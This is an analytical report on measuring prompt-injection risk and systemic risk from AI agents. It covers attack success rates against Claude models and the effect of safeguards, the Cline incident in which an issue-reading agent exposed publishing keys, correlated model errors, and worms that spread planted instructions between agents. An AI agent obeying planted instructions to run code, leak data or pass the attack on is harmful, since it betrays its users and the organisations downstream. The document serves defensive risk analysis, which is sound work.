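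An attack success rate of zero can mean that the attacker was too weak. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all attacks in a coding test with 200 attempts. In a test where the model operated a screen, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Anthropic later found that the standard version of the Shade attacker could no longer break its latest models in coding, so it worked with Gray Swan to train a stronger one. The new attacker succeeded against Opus 4.7, the next model in the series, in 60% of coding scenarios within 200 attempts.

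Fixed collections of attacks become outdated for the same reason. After the 2025 competition, Gray Swan turned the best attacks into a benchmark, and most models failed in nearly every scenario within ten attempts. By 2026, 100 attempts succeeded at least once against Opus 4.8 in only 9.6% of the scenarios that Anthropic reports. Anthropic has since dropped the benchmark because it no longer distinguishes between Anthropic's models.

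### Safeguards around the model

The rates in the table are for models without the protections that customers get. Anthropic's strongest protection for browsing inspects incoming data for planted instructions and blocks dangerous actions. With this protection, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.08%, and no attack worked against Opus 5. The test covered 129 scenarios, so the Opus 5 result is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.8% of similar scenarios.

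Results for an older generation of models suggest that safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic reports that in browser tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 13.8% of the time without safeguards. Switching to the stronger Opus 4.5 reduced the success rate to 8.0%, while adding improved safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 reduced it to 1.9%.

Safeguards are harder to assess when there are few test cases. In computer use, safeguards probably helped Opus 4.8 a little, as the attack success rate per attempt fell from 7.14% to 5.11%. However, the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Anthropic explains that this increase came from one extra scenario out of 14, in which one attempt out of 200 worked.

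Anthropic ran these tests on its own products, although it also publishes unflattering results. Comparing security alone doesn't show whether stricter safeguards make an agent less useful, which can happen when they treat harmless content as an attack. Anthropic accepted somewhat weaker resistance to attacks in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7, partly because the newer model disrupted fewer legitimate tasks.

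### Shares of successful attacks

Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, tested several kinds of agent and recorded more than 1,700 successful attacks. SecurityInfoWatch reports that 36% of the successful attacks on coding agents let the attacker run code on a developer's machine. Of the successful attacks on productivity agents, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, 91% leaked data unnoticed.

These percentages describe what happened after an attack had succeeded. They don't show how often attacks succeeded in the first place. The chance that an attempt causes a particular harm is:

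P(harm) = P(success) × P(harm given success)

Suppose testers attack each kind of agent 1,000 times. If 200 attacks on the coding agents succeed and 36% of those let the attacker run code, the attacker runs code in 72 cases. If 20 attacks on the productivity agents succeed and 91% of those leak data, there are about 18 leaks. The productivity agents have the higher percentage but a quarter as many harmful results. Other success rates could reverse the order. SecurityInfoWatch doesn't give the number of attempts for each group, so readers can't do this calculation with the real figures.

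The two outcomes also cause different harms. Running code on a developer's machine could expose cloud credentials, while a leak from an office assistant might reveal one calendar entry or a confidential merger plan. Straiker describes coding agents as the highest-risk deployment, but the percentages alone are not enough to justify that ranking.

### What a sound comparison needs

A company that wants to know which of Goel's three deployments carries the most risk should test the complete agents, with the credentials, network rules and safeguards they will have in use. Each deployment needs several different scenarios, repeated often enough to separate real differences from chance. Deciding how many scenarios are enough is still partly a matter of judgement. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find no widely accepted standard for when an agent has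 been tested enough.

To compare deployments fairly, attackers need equal skill, information and resources for each one. Giving them equal numbers of attempts may not be enough, because an attempt through a screen can take much longer than one through a text file. Giving them the same number of working hours would often be fairer. The test method can also greatly affect the results. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 1.1% of computer-use attempts in the public competition, but in 8.0% of browser attacks in Anthropic's own test, which gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment.

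The attacks must also adapt to each deployment's defences. If every deployment faces the same fixed list, the one that appears safest may be the one whose designers have seen the list. Dziemian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the weakest model when people attacked it live. But when they replayed a fixed set of successful attacks against every model, Qwen3 VL 235B and Nova 1 Premier both did worse than Gemini.

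Testers should measure the harm an agent actually causes. Many tests count an attack as successful when the agent makes a forbidden tool call, but in a real deployment the network might block that call. Testers could give each agent fake customer records and count how many reach a server standing in for the attacker's. For a build agent, they could check whether a harmful change reaches a copy of the live system. Huo and colleagues note that some recent benchmarks already judge agents by the resulting state of the system, rather than only by their final answers.

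Ranking agents by how much damage attacks do can reverse their ranking by attack success rate. Suppose attacks on one version of the online shop's agent succeed 0.5% of the time, but each success exposes the details of all 40,000 customers. The average attempt then exposes 200 customers' details. Another version uses a weaker model that attackers defeat 10% of the time, but its credential opens only the current customer's case, so the average attempt exposes 0.1 customers' details. Attacks on the second version succeed 20 times as often but expose 2,000 times fewer customers on average.

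## How do single scenarios support an analysis of systemic risk?

A leak from the online shop's agent harms the customers of one shop. To find out whether many organisations could be harmed at once, an analyst also needs to know what their agents have in common and what they pass to one another. A scenario about a single deployment gives only part of this information.

### Recurring weaknesses and linked failures

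Goel describes privilege amplification and the spread of ambient authority as "core systemic risk mechanisms". He means that these weaknesses recur across different designs, and he finds similar patterns in all three of his scenarios. In finance and infrastructure, systemic risk usually means that many failures are linked or happen together. A bank that can't repay its loans may cause the banks that lent to it to fail. Banks that never lent to one another may also fail in the same week because they all hold the same bonds and those bonds lose value.

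A weakness can be widespread without causing either kind of failure. Suppose 1,000 companies each leave a cloud key in their coding assistant's environment, and each key opens only that company's storage. If the assistants all read different repositories, a thief has to plant 1,000 instructions to steal every key. But if they all read the documentation of one popular package, a single planted sentence could reach every company on the same day and expose whatever each company's key opens.

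Many deployments can also fail together without any of these weaknesses. If a model provider has an outage, 1,000 well-designed agents may stop working in the same minute.

### The EU's legal definition

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk in a third way. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, limits it to risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models are widely used or because of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the businesses that build on a model.

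This definition only partly overlaps with linked failure. A model that helped one group make a chemical weapon could pose a systemic risk in the legal sense even if every agent worked properly. A malicious software package that compromised 1,000 agents at once could fall outside the definition. A much weaker model might have installed it just as readily, so the risk may not be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

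The EU's code of practice for these models requires scenarios. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

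*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires providers to write scenarios for every systemic risk they identify. Providers use these scenarios to model how each risk could arise, and estimate its probability and severity. The scenarios only have to be "appropriate" in number and detail. Providers must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A tendency to cascade is one of six characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk, but a risk can qualify as systemic without it.

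The chapter applies to models rather than whole AI systems, but Samwald and colleagues ask providers to consider the software a model may foreseeably be built into, and to test the model with tools like those it will have when deployed. A provider could therefore use a scenario like Goel's build pipeline to study how its model might assist a cyberattack. However, because each provider assesses its own model, each might see only its own share of the damage if a bad package compromised agents running on four providers' models.

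### Drawing the connections

An analyst can look for linked failures by drawing a graph in which each deployment is a node. The analyst connects two deployments if they share something or one uses the other's output.

| Link | Example | What one failure could do | What might limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Many companies' agents run on one model | The same planted sentence works on all of them | Permissions enforced outside the model |
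| Harness | Many agents use the same approval software | A faulty update removes everyone's approval step | Updating a few agents at a time |
| Package | Many agents install the same add-on | A malicious version runs wherever it is installed | Fixed versions, or a delay before updates |
| Credential | Two agents use one service account | A thief who robs one agent gets the other's access | A separate account for each |
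| Stored content | Two assistants read one shared folder | A planted instruction reaches both | Restrictions on who can write there |
| Output | A pipeline publishes a tool that others install | Harm passes from the publisher to its users | An independent check before installation |

Deployments that share a model, harness, package or credential can fail together even if they never communicate. An output passes only from the deployment that produces it to the one that uses it, so the analyst should draw that link as an arrow.

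With many deployments, giving each shared component its own node is easier. Joining every pair among 1,000 deployments that use the same model would take 499,500 lines, whereas joining each deployment to a node for the model takes 1,000.

To calculate what one failure could reach, let F₀ be the component or deployment that fails first. Then:

Fₙ₊₁ = Fₙ ∪ D(Fₙ)

D(Fₙ) is everything that depends on something in Fₙ, or accepts something from it, without a control that would stop the harm. The calculation is like the one for an agent's effective authority, but it continues into other organisations.

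It helps to calculate how many deployments a failure could reach twice, first assuming that every control fails and then assuming that only the tested controls work. If the failure reaches 300 deployments in the first case and five in the second, the tested controls protect 295 deployments, and the analyst knows which controls need the most care. Both results count the deployments that harm could reach, since a link doesn't guarantee that harm will spread along it.

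### Joining the three scenarios

Goel's three scenarios can form a single chain. Suppose a small firm gives away a tool that turns spreadsheets into charts. The firm's coding assistant reads a hostile README and adds harmful code to the tool. The firm's build pipeline checks that the charts still look right, then publishes the new version. Company-wide assistants at 400 other organisations use the tool. Of these, 100 stay on a fixed version and 300 check for updates once a day, at different times.

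If the firm withdraws the bad version after eight hours, about 100 of the 300 organisations will have installed it. In each of them, the harmful code can use whatever access the assistant gives its tools, which could include the organisation's private documents.

An analyst who studied only the firm's coding assistant would find a bad change to one repository. If she also studied the pipeline scenario, she would learn that the change could become a release. She would find the 100 other organisations only by asking who installs that release. Their own analysts might not see anything unusual, because the change would reach them as a routine update from a supplier they trust.

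The best place to stop this chain is before the release. One careful reviewer at the firm could protect all 400 organisations, whereas limiting the tool's access would require work at each of them. But the firm would have to pay the reviewer, and most of the benefit would go to organisations that don't pay the firm.

The organisations could also protect themselves by waiting two days before installing any update. None of them would then have installed this version, but they would also wait two days for urgent security fixes. The delay works only if somebody notices the problem in the meantime, which is less likely if everyone waits.

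### The Cline release

The unauthorised Cline release of February 2026 followed a similar path. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives Cline's own account of it.

| Step | What happened at Cline | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' text reaches an agent | An agent that could run commands read every new issue, and anyone on GitHub could open one | Giving the agent no command line |
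| The agent's job affects a release job | Both jobs could use the same cache | Keeping caches out of release jobs |
| The release job exposes a credential | The job had access to the keys for publishing Cline | Credentials that soon expire |
| Someone publishes a release | An exposed key for npm, a public package registry, still worked | Revoking the right key |
| Other people install it | The release was available for about eight hours | Waiting before installing updates |

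The last two steps are certain, and the earlier ones are likely but not proven. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used an issue to get the publishing keys, but does not say how the person who published the release obtained the npm key. He credits Adnan Khan, the researcher who reported the flaw, with finding signs of compromise in the nightly release jobs.

The release added only a command that installed a program called OpenClaw. Rizwan describes OpenClaw as a legitimate open-source project that poses no security risk. The Hacker News (2026) adds that it is an autonomous AI agent. A weakness in one agent's deployment therefore probably led to another agent being installed on developers' machines without their consent. The project's advisory on the release, reproduced in OSV's public vulnerability database as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as "low". This seems fair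 for the harm that occurred, but whoever controlled the key could have chosen a much more harmful program.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline did not act until he published it 39 days later, and then removed the vulnerable workflows within half an hour. The unauthorised release still came eight days after that. Removing an agent from the graph does not remove credentials already leaked through that agent, so an analyst should keep those credentials in the graph until someone confirms that they no longer work.

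Cline had tried to revoke the npm key, but staff deleted the wrong one. They then checked a management page, which showed no active keys because it didn't display the exposed one. An analyst relying on that page would have marked this link as broken when the key still worked. Cline now confirms revocation by testing the credential directly.

The damage did not spread to Cline's extensions for code editors. Cline had successfully replaced the publishing keys for its VS Code extension, and its JetBrains plugin had a separate repository with separate keys. If Cline had used one key to publish all three products, the same mistake would have exposed many more users.

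Each new Cline release carries a signed record that links it to a workflow run and a version of the source code. This makes it easier to spot a release that someone publishes from elsewhere with a stolen key. But an attacker who tampered with the official release job could make it produce a harmful release with a genuine record. Cline's decision to remove caches from jobs that handle publishing keys is therefore at least as important.

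Rizwan describes the path but doesn't report how many people installed the release. He also reports no further spread from the affected machines.

### Ten compromises or a thousand

Suppose there are 1,000 deployments, each with a 1% chance of compromise in a given year. If they fail independently, the expected number of compromises per year is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies from year to year, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Most years will have between 7 and 13 compromises, and only about one year in 300 will have 20 or more.

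Now suppose the whole risk comes from one shared component, which has a 1% chance of failing each year and compromises every deployment when it does. The expected number of compromises is still 10 a year, but there will be none in 99% of years and 1,000 in the others.

Real deployments will usually fall in between. Engineers who study *common-cause failures*, in which one cause disables several parts at once, often divide each part's risk into a shared portion and a separate portion. The middle column of this table assumes that a tenth of the risk is shared, so the shared component has a 0.1% chance of failing and each deployment has a separate risk of 0.9%.

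| | Independent | One-tenth shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected compromises per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 31 | 99 |
| Chance of a year with none | 0.004% | 0.01% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail together | Practically zero | 0.1% | 1% |

Sharing a tenth of the risk makes the standard deviation ten times as large, but most years would look almost the same as if the deployments were independent. A company may therefore learn very little about a shared risk from past incidents. Even if all the risk were shared, there would be a 90% chance of ten years in a row without an incident (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and the company might reasonably but wrongly conclude that its agents were safe.

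The difference matters to an insurer. If each compromise costs £100,000, the average yearly loss is £1 million in all three cases. An insurer with £3 million in reserve could survive almost any year if the failures were independent, but a failure of the shared component would cost it £100 million. Insurers call this build-up of linked claims *accumulation*. To estimate it, they choose one event, such as the failure of a large cloud provider, and add up the claims it would trigger across all their policies. Bank regulators' stress tests similarly apply the same shock to many banks at once. An insurer can estimate accumulation for agents only if it knows which customers use which components, so it needs much the same graph as the security analyst.

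The assumption that everyone fails together is extreme. Cline's bad release, for example, threatened only people who installed that version during the eight hours. An insurer could therefore write a second scenario in which the shared component fails but only a third of its users are exposed.

### Do different models fail independently?

One apparent solution is to divide the 1,000 deployments equally between two models. If each model has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and they fail independently, the chance that both fail that year is 0.01%, and the chance that at least one fails is about 2%. The company would therefore have more incidents than with a single model, but far fewer that affect all 1,000 deployments.

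Some evidence suggests that models don't fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wrong answers of hundreds of models. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would choose the same one a third of the time. In one collection of tests, two related models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of theirs, although they have no publicly stated connection. Buying models from two suppliers may therefore provide less variety than it seems to.

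More accurate models tended to share more errors. If this continues, companies that switch to better models may each make fewer mistakes but be more likely to make the same ones.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The study suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architecture as possible reasons. It also notes that the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

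These correlations are weak evidence on their own that the models share a flaw. The study measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the same outcome enters both models' errors. If two people independently picked probabilities at random between 0 and 100%, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. Skilled forecasters would have a different baseline, so this example doesn't show that the models fail independently. The matching wrong answers in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* are stronger evidence of a shared flaw.

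Neither study tests security. Two models could give the same wrong answers to exam questions but respond differently to a planted instruction. The competition by Dziemian and colleagues is more relevant, because they took attacks that had succeeded against one model and replayed them on others. A company that wants to use a second model as a safeguard should do the same with its own agents. If half of the instructions that deceive the first model also deceive the second, the second model stops only half of those attacks, however rarely it fails in ordinary use.

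### Attacks that spread between agents

A shared component can harm many agents that never interact, whereas a *worm* spreads when each compromised system passes the attack to others. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits an earlier project, Morris II, with showing that a planted prompt can make AI applications copy it to other applications. Another project, Prompt Infection, showed that instructions can spread through messages between models. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes an attack that needs no human action and spreads between different agent frameworks through saved files that agents reread.

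The graph therefore needs a link between two deployments if one can read what the other saves, even if their harnesses differ. It also needs to include read-only access, because *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* finds that reading can be more dangerous than writing. An analyst who only asked which agents could change a shared folder would miss the agents most likely to pick up the instruction from it.

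How widely a worm spreads depends on R, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises. Suppose ten other agents read each agent's output. If a planted instruction works on 5% of readers, R is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and each attack compromises about two agents in total, including the first (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2). If it works on 20%, R is 2. The number of newly compromised agents then doubles each round, and the tenth round alone could add 1,024 if that many remain uncompromised.

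A fourfold increase in the attack success rate can therefore turn a minor incident into a very large one. The company could also reduce the number of agents that read each output. With only two, even a 20% success rate gives an R of 0.4, and the attack soon dies out.

This calculation assumes that readers respond independently, which is doubtful if all the agents use the same model. An instruction that works on one of them may work on nearly all, and many others may work on none. The average success rate would then hide the few instructions that can spread.

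The research shows that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed between companies with ordinary access controls. In the Hugging Face incident, agents recruited one another in large numbers, but they were all part of one developer's test. *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026), which summarises a response to NIST from two US computing research organisations, lists cascades from one compromised agent to others among the problems that current security models do not yet fully address.

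### Links between organisations

A sceptic could argue that a few scenarios will never reveal these connections. The firm that publishes the chart tool may not know who installs it. A hospital and its payroll provider may use the same package in their agents without either knowing that the other does. Even if each wrote an excellent scenario, neither scenario would show that one bad release could stop both the hospital's appointments and its staff's pay.

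Choosing representative deployments can make shared dependencies easier to miss. If a company has 200 similar agents and studies one, it learns how an attack on that agent would work but may overlook that all 200 depend on the same gateway. The company should therefore keep a list of components for every deployment, even if it writes full scenarios for only a few.

The best argument for using single scenarios is that they show analysts where to look for systemic risk. For Cline, a careful ten-field record would have included issues that anyone could write, a cache that the release job also used, and a package that strangers installed. Cline's staff could have found all of this without identifying any users. They could then have checked the package's download count in the registry to estimate roughly how many people a bad release could reach.

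This reply is convincing for links that start or end at a deployment someone has described, but less so for the hospital and the payroll company. Each would have to examine hundreds of ordinary components without knowing which ones matter to the other, so somebody has to compare their lists. A package registry can count downloads, a model provider can count customers, and an insurer can ask for component lists before it sells a policy, but each sees only part of the graph.

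Governments could help to combine these views. Riggs and colleagues report that respondents to NIST's request saw a role for government in helping organisations share information. Under the EU's code, signatories report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which can then compare reports from several providers. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Cline release probably would not have met that definition, although an attacker could have used the same route to do much more harm. A system for finding links between organisations should therefore also collect reports of near misses.

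Sharing a complete dependency graph would also show an attacker which component to target. A regulator could instead publish how many deployments depend on each component, without naming the organisations. These counts would show, for example, that a volunteer's package supports 10,000 agents and needs a second reviewer, though an attacker could also use them to choose a target.
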